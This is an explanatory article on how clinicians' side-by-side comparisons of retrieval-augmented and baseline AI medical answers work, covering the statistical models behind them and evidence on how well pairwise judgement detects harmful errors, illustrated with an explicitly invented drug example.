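# Clinicians comparing retrieval-augmented and baseline AI answers side by side: what the method shows and how well it reflects practice

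## What clinicians are shown and what they are asked

In a side-by-side, or pairwise, comparison of medical AI, a clinician reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. Researchers use this method to test, among other things, whether retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) improves medical answers. In RAG, a language model receives passages from a document collection or the web along with the question. The baseline answer is the one the model gives without such passages.

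More than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice, according to Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR. The company OpenEvidence estimates that about 40% of physicians use its product, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature. There is little independent evidence on whether these tools help patients, so for now much of the argument depends on what clinicians think of the answers.

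### How retrieval changes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After its first round of training, mostly on web text, a model can do little more than continue a document. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at that stage, which was continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida and the calendar for 2009. Later rounds of training teach the model to treat the text as a question and answer it.

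In both cases the medical content comes from the model's parameters, which are numbers fixed after training, so it doesn't include a dosing rule that changed last month. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that, as a result, the model's knowledge may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, the model sometimes invents answers, and it cannot point to the passage that supports a correct one.

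Retrieval puts the missing text into the prompt. The system that Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, built for their study is a typical one. They took textbooks, guidelines and research articles from a medical school's curriculum and cut the text into chunks of 1,000 tokens. A small second model, the embedding model, turned each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. All of this happened before anyone asked a question. When a question came in, the embedding model turned it into a vector $q$ as well, and the system scored every stored passage $p$ by the cosine of the angle between the two:

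$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system added the five best-scoring passages to the prompt. The language model, with its parameters unchanged, then wrote its answer token by token as before.

A high cosine similarity between a passage and the question means that they are about roughly the same topic. The passage may still lack the answer, and the model may overlook a good passage or use a bad one. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, therefore had experts check the retrieved passages, the model's use of them and the final answer separately. Their system also differed from that of Mingole and colleagues in that it supplied sixteen passages, from sources that included PubMed, Wikipedia and clinical guidelines. Newer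 systems vary even more. Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines, where the designer fixes the order of the steps, from agents, where the model determines during the run whether to search, for what, and how often.

### One comparison from start to finish

Clinicians often ask these systems about drugs and doses. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected clinicians' questions, including what dose of propofol to use for intubation and which oral antibiotics should follow ceftriaxone and doxycycline when a patient goes home. An invented question of the same kind shows how a comparison works.

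Velotrine is an antibiotic invented for this example. Its label sets the dose at 200 mg once a day for patients whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. The label also warns that velotrine strengthens the blood thinner warfarin, so patients taking both drugs need a clotting test within three days. A doctor asks what dose to give a 78-year-old with pneumonia who has a clearance of 25 mL/min and takes warfarin.

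The baseline answer recommends 200 mg twice a day, double the correct dose, but it mentions warfarin and advises the clotting test. The retrieval-augmented answer gives 200 mg once a day and cites the label, but it leaves out warfarin because the retriever found the chunk with the dosing table and missed the one on interactions. Each answer contains a harmful error, meaning a wrong statement or an omission that could injure a patient if someone acted on the answer.

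The study software places the two answers on the screen in random order, without naming the systems that produced them. For example, the baseline answer might appear on the left as Answer A and the retrieval-augmented answer on the right as Answer B. The clinician reads both, recognises the right dose in B and picks B. The software then matches the letter to the system and records a win for retrieval.

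Readers may favour whichever answer they see first. Random placement makes this bias affect both systems equally over many pairs, although it cannot correct any single judgement. Hiding the systems' names helps keep brand loyalty or dislike from influencing the ratings.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used software that drew two of four systems at random for each question and randomised which one appeared as A. A custom display gave both answers the same formatting. Neither the physicians nor the statistician who analysed the results knew which systems were in the study. The researchers discarded ratings that took under ten seconds.

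Citations are harder to blind. The choice of sources and the style of reference can give a system away, so Feng and colleagues showed about two thirds of their physicians the text alone and treated those ratings as the primary result. The remaining physicians saw citations too. For a study of retrieval this is an awkward trade. With the citations on screen, a clinician can often guess which answer had documents behind it. Without them, the clinician loses the means of checking the answer, which is a good part of what retrieval is for. (The text-only physicians still had to say which answer had the more authoritative sources, and could go only by what the prose mentioned.)

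### What the clinician can enter

The clinician in the example had two buttons. Other studies offer more, and the same opinion of the velotrine answers is recorded differently in each format.

| Format | What the clinician enters | A plausible record for the velotrine pair |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | B wins |
| Choice with a tie | A, B or equal | B wins, or "equal" if the two errors seem equally bad |
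| Choice with "neither" | A, B, tie or neither | Neither |
| Graded preference | Five steps from "A much better" to "B much better" | B somewhat better |
| Isolated rating | A score for each answer, without the other beside it | A: validity 2, harm 4; B: validity 4, harm 3 (out of 5) |
| Rubric | A mark for each item on a fixed list | A: dose wrong, warfarin covered; B: dose right, warfarin missing |

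A forced choice doesn't record that anything was wrong with B. A graded preference doesn't either, because "somewhat better" describes only the gap between two answers and could apply equally to two excellent ones. A tie is ambiguous in the same way. The danger is recorded only if the clinician can reject both answers, score each for harm, or mark specific content as wrong or missing. Even a rubric loses information when the marks are added up. Here each answer gets one item out of two, although the errors are quite different.

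Published studies use most of these formats. Mingole and colleagues asked medical professionals to select the more clinically appropriate answer. Only one of 212 pairs ended in a neutral vote, so the format was close to a forced choice in practice. In the same project, physicians rated the baseline answers in isolation, from 0 to 5 on four scales, one of which was harm. MedArena, the website that Wu and colleagues run for clinicians, offers A, B, tie and neither, and an optional comment box. One clinician wrote "Both are wrong" in the box and explained what each model had misread in a microscope image. Kim and colleagues used a rubric, with experts checking each answer against a list of statements that a correct answer must contain.

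The wording of the question matters about as much as the buttons. Feng and colleagues asked which answer was more accurate, more useful for care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete, each on a five-step scale. In the velotrine case, a clinician could easily prefer B on accuracy and A on completeness. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) reported a similar pattern on a larger scale. A language model compared paired hospital summaries once for omissions and once for additions, counting only those that the evidence supported. The preferred summary changed in 102 of the 135 cases with a clear verdict on both. This figure does not carry over to clinicians choosing between answers, because a model made the judgments and the texts were summaries, but it is a good reason to check which criterion a reported preference was based on.

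None of the five questions Feng and colleagues asked physicians is directly about harm, but some other designs include one that is. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of anonymised replies to 100 patient questions on seven criteria, including safety and risk management, and could call a tie on any of them. *MeditronFO* (2026) also separates safety from clarity and completeness, though its instructions are for a language model acting as judge, and it forbids an overall verdict. Asking about safety separately prevents good prose from making up for a dangerous recommendation. But because the question is comparative, an answer can be judged the safer of the two and still be unsafe.

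### Two contrasts that look alike

Studies that set "retrieval" against "no retrieval" are often doing one of two different things.

In the velotrine example, the same model wrote both answers, and only the passages in the prompt differed. Mingole and colleagues used this design with four models, and Kim and colleagues used it with two, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. If clinicians prefer one answer in such a design, the cause is retrieval or something retrieval changed, such as length or tone. The finding is still specific to the system tested. Giving a model five chunks from a medical school's curriculum is different from giving it sixteen passages from PubMed and elsewhere, and one may help where the other does harm.

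Feng and colleagues compared OpenEvidence, a specialised product, with three general models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5). The two sides differ in almost everything, including the underlying model, the documents it can draw on, its instructions and the tuning of its answers for doctors. The general models also had web search switched on, so the study had no arm without access to retrieval. A hospital choosing what to buy may want this comparison, but it cannot show what retrieval contributed. The MedArena rankings cannot show this either, because the three of its twelve models that could cite web sources competed against different models.

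The cleaner design also becomes ambiguous when the model is an agent that controls when it searches. "With retrieval" may then mean only that a search tool was available, and on some questions both answers could come from the model's parameters. A study of such a system needs to log whether the model ran a search for each question.

### From psychology to language models

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces the idea of asking people to compare options back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. His 1927 law of comparative judgment treats each option as having a value that varies randomly around an average. A person sometimes picks the option with the lower average, and does so more often when the two averages are close. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a related model that uses the results of pairwise comparisons to give each option a strength score.

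Side-by-side comparison came into AI as a way to train systems. Lambert traces its main line of development to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people chose between stretches of play by a program learning Atari games, and the program learned from those choices. Researchers began applying the technique to language models in 2019, and it was later used to train InstructGPT, a model for following instructions, and ChatGPT. In this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the second model but, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) explains, still depends on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. RLHF is now one of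 several stages of training, and Lambert still considers it an open question whether pairwise choices capture people's preferences as intended.

Side-by-side comparison then returned from model training to evaluation. Chatbot Arena, a public website, let anyone vote between two models' answers, and Wu and colleagues modelled MedArena on it but admitted only clinicians. Mingole and colleagues cite RLHF as the precedent for their own comparison. Many of the models that clinicians now judge have already been trained to produce answers that people prefer over a rival, so both answers can be expected to sound persuasive.

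The value of such a comparison depends on three questions. The first is whether comparing answers measures quality better than scoring them singly. Mingole and colleagues suggest that it does, saying that studies of isolated answers may apply their criteria inconsistently. The second is whether the comparison resembles practice. They write that pairwise comparison improves ecological validity (roughly, a test's likeness to real work or its power to predict results there) because it reflects how clinicians decide. The third is whether it can detect harm. Wu and colleagues concede that clinicians may favour an answer that is wrong but persuasive. In the velotrine case, the clinician who chose B made a sensible choice between the two answers, but the patient on warfarin would still have gone without a clotting test.

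## What a choice between two answers can and cannot measure

### Cancelling the judge's strictness

Suppose two doctors score the same two answers from 0 to 5. The strict doctor gives A a 2 and B a 3, and the lenient doctor gives A a 4 and B a 5. They agree that B is better. But in a study where each doctor scores only some of the answers, the lenient doctor may score A and the strict doctor B, which would put A ahead 4 to 3.

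A pairwise comparison avoids this. Write $a$ and $b$ for the quality of the two answers and $s$ for a doctor's strictness, which lowers both by the same amount. The doctor's choice depends on the difference between the two impressions:

$$(a-s)-(b-s)=a-b$$

A judge's strictness does not affect which of two answers they choose as better. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, lists this first among the method's advantages for research on British examinations, where examiners compared scripts from different examination boards to see whether the same grade required work of the same quality. Examiners only had to choose the better script in each pair, so how good either seemed in absolute terms did not matter.

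Comparing two answers cancels out a doctor's strictness only if it affects both answers equally. A doctor who is hard on omissions and easy on wordiness will still choose differently from a colleague with the opposite habits. If every doctor scores both answers separately, an analyst can also cancel out equal strictness by subtracting one score from the other, and still has the original scores. Comparison therefore has its clearest advantage where different doctors would otherwise score different answers.

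### From votes to distances

Thurstone's law of comparative judgement, in which the impression an option makes varies from one look to the next, converts a share of votes into a distance in quality. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, took the most common impression of a specimen of handwriting, say, as its scale value $S$ and called the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the impressions its "discriminal dispersion". The law is

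$$S_1-S_2=x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the standard normal z-score for the share of comparisons specimen 1 wins, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions. In the simplest version, Case V, the dispersions are equal and $r$ is zero, so the distance is $1.414\,x_{12}$ dispersions. A system that wins 60% of its comparisons has $x_{12}=0.25$ and is 0.36 dispersions ahead.

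Both simplifications are open to doubt. Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes $r$ positive, and that a mediocre specimen looks worse beside a fine one, which makes $r$ negative. He expected this contrast effect to be slight for complex specimens and set $r$ to zero. He thought Case V suitable only for "rather coarse scaling". Dispersions could easily be unequal for medical answers. A reference to a guideline, for example, might reassure some doctors and irritate others, so that impressions of that answer vary more. Equal win rates can then reflect different gaps in quality. If the dispersions are equal, a 60% win rate corresponds to a distance of 0.36 of that dispersion, but if one is twice the other, the distance is 0.57 of the smaller one.

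Length also makes comparison harder, because an examiner has to read one script and then the other, whereas Thurstone's judges could take in a handwriting sample at a glance. Bramley, quoted in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022), suspects that judges of long texts may fall back on an internal standard, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. Medical answers are shorter than most exam scripts, but a doctor still has to read them one after the other.

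Supporters of comparison often claim that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. Leech and Chambers, in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements*, describe relative decisions as "often considered easier". *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* finds little evidence for the claim in the research on educational assessment, which mostly cites Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming. Laming wrote that all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another, but he added that these judgments are "little better than ordinal", which people who quote him usually leave out.

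### What changes when the options are side by side

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, from separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one. In one experiment it reviews, students imagined hiring a programmer for a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate offered, on average, $26,800 to the more experienced programmer and $32,700 to the one with higher grades. Students who saw both reversed the order, offering $33,200 and $31,200 respectively.

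The students knew what a good grade was, but they couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw it next to 10. Hsee and colleagues propose the evaluability hypothesis as the explanation. Under this hypothesis, attributes that are hard to judge alone gain weight relative to easy ones when options are compared side by side.

An experiment with CD players tested this directly. One player had less distortion and the other held more discs. Most people can judge disc capacity without a comparison, but few know whether 0.01% distortion is good. Participants who saw only one player offered $212 for the one with less distortion and $256 for the one that held more discs. Those who saw both offered more for the player with less distortion, $228 to $204. When the researchers told other participants the range of distortion on the market, the player with less distortion drew higher offers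 whether participants saw one player ($222 to $177) or both ($222 to $186).

Comparing two options side by side can correct a mistake people make when they judge each one alone. Hsee (1998) asked people to value two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and some broken ones. People who saw only one set valued the smaller set more highly, apparently because the broken pieces spoiled the larger one. People who saw both valued the larger set more, as they should. Similarly, a doctor who scores answers one at a time might undervalue a long medical answer that has all the content of a short one, plus some useful advice and a clumsy paragraph.

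The same mechanism can also work against safety. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment on hypothetical elections in which one candidate would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. Participants who rated the candidates separately favoured the one with the clean record, while those who saw both voted for the one with the conviction. Comparison gives much more weight to the number of jobs, which is hard to judge alone, but adds little to the conviction, which people can recognise as bad without seeing a second candidate.

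A harmful error that a doctor recognises is somewhat like the conviction, in that double the correct dose of a familiar drug is bad whatever the other answer contains. In a side-by-side comparison, however, the doctor weighs the error against differences in coverage and clarity that they would barely have noticed in a single answer. The analogy is loose, since the participants were not doctors judging medical advice, and many doctors would reject any answer that gave a dangerous dose. But the evaluability hypothesis gives a reason to expect such errors to carry less weight in a comparison than when each answer is judged alone, and no reason to expect them to carry more.

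Comparing two answers should add least for a doctor who works in the field of the question. A kidney specialist can judge a dose for a patient with failing kidneys without seeing an alternative. A dermatologist may need the second answer to notice that the dose is in question, and even then may not know which answer is right.

Better instructions can give people who rate one answer at a time some of the knowledge they would get from comparing two. In another experiment described by Hsee and colleagues, 294 students rated a university applicant's potential from a single test score. When students didn't know the range of scores, their average ratings ran only from 5.1 out of 10 for the lowest score to 5.8 for the highest. When they knew the best and worst scores, the averages ran from 3.0 to 8.3. A rating scale that describes what a 1 and a 5 look like might help doctors who see one answer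 at a time as much.

Side-by-side judgement can also exaggerate small differences. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper who compares two loudspeakers, hears that the ugly one sounds slightly better and buys it. At home, with nothing to compare it with, the shopper no longer notices the better sound but has to look at the speaker every day. Hsee and colleagues conclude that joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option, but that separate evaluation may better predict how people will experience an option they use alone.

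Side-by-side comparison may also favor longer answers. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, report four studies in which people "average" information when they see one option and "add" it when they see two. Adding a modest item to a strong résumé would therefore hurt it when seen alone but help it when seen beside another. Retrieval often gives a model more material to include, so extra points of minor value may help the retrieval-augmented answer in a comparison when they would not help it in an isolated rating.

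### The Bradley–Terry model and its missing zero

When a study compares several systems, analysts usually turn the votes into one score per system. The Bradley–Terry model does this with a logistic curve, which is easier to compute than Thurstone's normal curve and has almost the same shape. Ernst Zermelo had described the model in 1928, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), well before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. If A has score $a$ and B has score $b$, then

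$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(a-b))}$$

If systems A, B and C have scores of 1.4, 1.0 and 0, the difference between A and B is 0.4. Since $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$ is 0.60, A should beat B in 60% of comparisons. The same formula implies that B should beat C in 73% and A should beat C in 80%.

An analyst works in the opposite direction, from votes to scores. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, the estimated difference in their scores is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(60/40)=0.41$. For two systems, this is only the win rate in another unit. For three or more, the model can predict the result of an untested pairing, provided that one scale of quality explains all the votes. That assumption could fail if, for example, A beats B on clarity, B beats C on dosing and C beats A on completeness. The estimate also breaks down when one system wins every comparison, because raising its score always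 improves the fit, so no finite score fits best.

Now add the same number $k$ to every score:

$$(a+k)-(b+k)=a-b$$

Adding the same number to every score changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the probability of any set of votes, which depends only on those predictions. Scores of 1.4, 1.0 and 0 therefore fit the votes as well as 11.4, 11.0 and 10, or −8.6, −9.0 and −10. More votes make the estimated differences between scores more precise but don't help to choose among these sets. Statisticians say that the level of the scores is not identified. Three systems that all give excellent answers can produce the same votes, and receive the same scores, as three that all give dangerous ones.

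To get a unique set of scores, an analyst has to set the zero point by convention, either by giving one reference system a score of zero or by making all the scores sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) prove in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that the second convention gives the smallest total variance in the estimated scores. They also show that a poorly chosen reference system can add its uncertainty to the other systems' scores. These are good reasons to prefer the second convention, but a score of zero has no medical meaning under either.

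The algebra is the same as at the start of this section, with $k$ in place of the doctor's strictness. Subtraction removes anything the two answers have in common. This makes votes from strict and lenient doctors comparable, but it also lets a doctor who finds both answers excellent cast the same vote as one who finds both dangerous.

Examination researchers ran into this problem. Bramley reports that their studies could show that one board's scripts were better than another's, but could not relate the gap to marks on either exam, so nobody could tell whether it was large enough to matter. A medical study also needs to relate its votes to an outside standard. For instance, it could include among the competing answers one that doctors have separately judged barely acceptable.

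### What ties add

In 1970 Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. The probabilities of the three outcomes are in the proportions

$$A\text{ wins}:B\text{ wins}:\text{tie}=e^{a}:e^{b}:\delta\,e^{(a+b)/2}$$

where $\delta$ sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, list the model's main properties. Ties are most likely between equally strong competitors, where their probability is $\delta/(2+\delta)$. If the result is not a tie, the chance that A wins is exactly the Bradley–Terry one.

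With $\delta=0.5$, two equal systems tie in 20% of comparisons. If A leads B by 0.4, wins for A, wins for B and ties occur in the ratio 1.49:1:0.61, so A wins 48% of comparisons, B wins 32% and 20% are ties. A wins 60% of the comparisons that are not ties.

An older model, by Rao and Kupper, records a tie whenever the perceived difference between two options falls below a threshold. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Rao and Kupper thought some judges cannot detect small differences and so have no real preference. The model's drawback, noted in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), is that the decided votes no longer follow the logistic curve.

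Davidson's model also fits well with the win difference, which is wins minus losses divided by all comparisons. Firth and colleagues show that if every system meets every other equally often, the model ranks systems by wins plus half their ties. For $N$ comparisons with $W$ wins, $L$ losses and $T$ ties,

$$\frac{W+T/2}{N}=\frac12+\frac{W-L}{2N}$$

so the win difference gives the same ranking in such a study.

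Allowing ties still doesn't show how good either answer is on an absolute scale. In a model that includes ties, adding $k$ to both answers' scores multiplies the terms for a win, a loss and a tie by $e^k$, so the probabilities don't change. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians who saw the answers without citations preferred Gemini to Claude on accuracy in 28.5% of comparisons and Claude to Gemini in 26.4%. The remaining 45% were ties, which could mean that both answers were accurate or that both contained equally serious mistakes. A "neither" button helps only if the analyst doesn't count those votes as ties.

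### A hundred pairs

A doctor who notices a harmful error in one answer will vote for the other, but these votes may change the win rate only slightly.

In a hypothetical comparison, systems A and B answer the same 100 questions. A gives 6 harmful answers and B gives 2, never to the same question, so 92 pairs contain no harmful answer. A's answers are clearer, and doctors prefer them in 60% of those 92 pairs, for an average of 55.2 wins. In the other 8 pairs, a doctor who notices the error chooses the other answer. A doctor who misses it chooses on clarity and picks A 60% of the time.

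| Harmful errors noticed | A's wins in 92 clean pairs | A's wins in the 6 pairs where A is harmful | A's wins in the 2 pairs where B is harmful | A's total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 60.0 |
| Half | 55.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 58.6 |
| All | 55.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 57.2 |

System A wins even though it is three times as likely to give a harmful answer, and even when doctors catch every error and always let it decide their vote. A's win rate rises as doctors miss more errors, but the difference between doctors who catch every error and those who catch none is less than 3 percentage points. A study of 100 pairs could not distinguish that difference from chance.

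If clinicians detected every harmful answer, A would need 18 harmful answers to B's 2 to lose its lead. A would then win 48 of the 80 clean pairs and the two in which B's answer was harmful, for a total of 50 of the 100 pairs. With the original 6 and 2, A stays ahead if it wins more than about 52% of the clean pairs.

Harmful errors are rare, and because each pair counts as one vote, a vote against a dangerous dose has the same weight as a vote for a tidier paragraph. A graded scale helps somewhat if analysts give more weight to "much better" than to "somewhat better". But a doctor who has already rated a well-organised answer "much better" than a rambling one can't give a stronger rating when the worse answer recommends a lethal dose.

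### One model compared with itself

In the example, the two systems never made a harmful error on the same question. This is unlikely when the baseline and retrieval-augmented answers come from the same model. If the retrieved passages don't help, the model may write nearly the same answer as it would have without them, including any error.

Suppose that in the velotrine example the retriever had missed the dosing table as well as the warfarin interaction. Both answers could then have recommended double the correct dose. A doctor who doesn't know the drug would see no disagreement to investigate, and might take the second answer as confirmation of the first. The doctor would then vote for whichever answer reads better, and the study would count that vote as a win like any other.

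To see what this does to the results, sort the harmful errors in 100 pairs into $s$ that both answers share, $u$ that only the baseline answer contains and $v$ that only the retrieval-augmented answer contains. The difference in harmful answers between the two is

$$(s+u)-(s+v)=u-v$$

and $s$ disappears, as $k$ did. Let retrieval remove 4 harmful errors and introduce 1. Assume that doctors notice both kinds and prefer the retrieval-augmented answer in 60% of the remaining 95 pairs. Retrieval then wins 57 plus 4, or 61%. If there are no shared errors, the retrieval-augmented system gives 1 harmful answer in 100. If there are 40, it gives 41. The win rate is 61% either way, provided the doctors judge shared-error pairs on clarity as they do clean ones.

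Ignoring errors that both answers share is reasonable when the aim is to learn whether retrieval improves the answers, because retrieval neither caused nor fixed them. In this example, the right measure of retrieval's effect on safety is the 4 errors it removed against the 1 it introduced. The 61% is a poor measure of that effect, because 57 of the 61 wins came from pairs in which clarity decided the vote. A hospital also needs to know how often the system will give harmful advice, and the shared errors may matter most for that.

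Scoring each answer for harm, as well as choosing between them, shows how often the chosen answer is also the safer one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) defines a Safety Non-Informativeness Rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer's safety score is no higher than the rejected answer's. This includes cases where the chosen answer scores lower, which the paper also reports separately as the Safety Contradiction Rate. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the share of pairs with equal scores. Some of these are pairs of safe answers and others are pairs that share an error, so the analyst has to check the scores themselves to distinguish them.

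### Can comparison expose an omission?

The best argument for comparison as a safety check is that it can reveal what an answer leaves out. A doctor reading a single answer has to remember what it should include, but a second answer may mention something the first omits. In the velotrine example, a doctor who read only the answer with the right dose could easily have missed that it lacked advice on warfarin, which the baseline answer supplied.

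The evaluability hypothesis, which holds that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison, supports this argument. Hsee and colleagues discuss the "Dr. Fox" studies, in which students rated expressive lecturers who said little above duller ones who covered the material in depth. Herbert Marsh suggested that students can judge expressiveness from past experience but lack a similar standard for how much a lecture covers. He predicted that ratings would reflect content better if students compared a lecture rich in content with a thin one. How much a medical answer covers is probably hard to judge from that answer alone for the same reason.

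Comparing two answers can reveal an omission only if one of them includes the missing information. When the same model writes both answers, both will omit a warning if the model doesn't produce it unaided and the retriever doesn't find it.

Even a doctor who notices that an answer leaves out the warfarin advice may choose it because it gives the correct dose.

The doctor also has to know whether the extra item matters. If people add up information when they compare, as Weaver and Garcia found, a longer answer may get credit for a warning that doesn't apply to the patient as well as for one that does. Physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues took a median of 127 seconds to submit a comparison, including ratings on five criteria, which left little time to check an unfamiliar warning against a drug label.

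An extra item can also be false. Suppose the baseline answer had warned that velotrine must never be taken with statins, when no such interaction exists. The retrieval-augmented answer would have been right to leave the warning out, but to a doctor who didn't know the drug, this omission would have looked the same as the missing advice on warfarin.

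## Experiments that set comparison against isolated rating

If people weigh an answer's qualities differently when they see a second answer beside it, they should sometimes choose the answer that gets the lower rating in isolation. Several research groups have tested this by collecting both isolated ratings and side-by-side choices for AI answers. Most of their judges were crowd workers, lawyers or language models, so the results may not apply to doctors.

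### Ratings and choices that disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used 500 pairs of answers that Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model, wrote in response to everyday instructions. Thirteen workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid piecework website, scored the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the answers in each pair and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers pooled three workers' judgements on each item and converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 for A and a 4 for B counted as a preference for A. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

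| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: A better | Comparison: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings favour A | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings favour B | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The ratings and the choices gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs. Most of the disagreements were mild. In 45% of pairs one method produced a winner and the other a tie, and only about 14% were reversals. Still, if the ratings and choices had been unrelated, with the same overall shares of wins and ties, they would have matched in 33% of pairs. When both methods produced a winner, they disagreed on which answer won about a third of the time.

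Some of this disagreement comes from having different people do the rating and the comparing, not from the method. Even among the workers who compared, one worker matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side said "equal". Bansal and colleagues also had one language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, judge about 42,000 pairs both ways. Its ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of them, but it called so many pairs equal that outright reversals made up only 9%.

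Bansal and colleagues think that judges attend to different qualities when they rate answers than when they compare them. Their evidence is a set of explanations that workers wrote for a few pairs, which are not all consistent. The paper's summary describes raters who rewarded dense answers and comparers who cared more about accuracy, but in one of its worked examples the comparers liked an answer for its density and the raters marked it down for the same reason. The ratings support a simpler explanation, because pairs on which the methods picked opposite winners had closer ratings than pairs on which they agreed. When two answers are close, a small shift in attention or a little noise is enough to change the winner.

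The method also affected whether one system looked clearly better than the other. Bansal and colleagues trained one system on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and measured how much each improved on the original model's win rate against a fixed rival. When crowd workers compared answers, the system trained on choices gained 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings gained 5.3. When crowd workers rated answers singly, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively, a difference too small to matter.

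### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

When two methods disagree, researchers can tell which one is right only by testing them on pairs of answers where they know beforehand which answer is better or what has been changed.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used four language models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges, with no human judges. The researchers started with pairs of answers to conversational questions and recorded which answer each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, including any wrong ones. When the judges compared the pairs again, they switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the order of the scores switched in only about 9%. The rates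 were similar for all three kinds of rewriting, ranging from 34.9% to 35.5% in comparisons and from 9.0% to 9.7% in separate scores.

A flip may correct a wrong original preference, so the researchers ran a firmer test using instructions with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers obeyed every rule, separate scoring gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but judges comparing them declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. When one answer broke a rule, both methods usually identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer sound assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two of its three rules. The accuracy of separate scoring barely changed.

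Coarse scoring can't fully explain why the scores were stable. A judge who gives every answer a 6 would also produce stable scores, but these scores separated answers that followed the rules from answers that broke them.

The finding may not hold for doctors. The judges were open models that are now well behind the best ones, and the rules they had to check were about formatting. A doctor who knows the right dose of velotrine probably won't vote for a confident answer that doubles it, but one who doesn't know the dose is more like these models, because tone is one of the few differences they can judge by.

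### Lawyers with and without a rubric

The evidence for comparison comes mainly from law. To explain why they used comparisons, Feng and colleagues write that recent work has found rubrics "substantially less accurate", particularly in fields that demand high expertise. They cite *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged AI-written legal work.

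The study used 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as revising an indemnification clause to favour a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote many responses to each task and was told to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects at once, including depth, precision and completeness. The lawyers alternated between two methods from task to task. On half of their tasks, they saw three responses, one from each level, two at a time and chose the better of each pair. On the other half, they scored three responses one by one against a rubric written by legal experts, which gave points for required content and deducted them for faults such as invented material. No lawyer gave a simple overall score, so the study compares pairwise choice only with rubric scoring, not with other kinds of isolated rating.

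The lawyers' choices matched the intended order in 66.9% of comparisons, and their rubric totals matched it in 54.2%, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The gap widened greatly when the researchers pooled all the judgements on each task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the intended order and 0 is no relation, comparison averaged 0.91 and the rubrics 0.15. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

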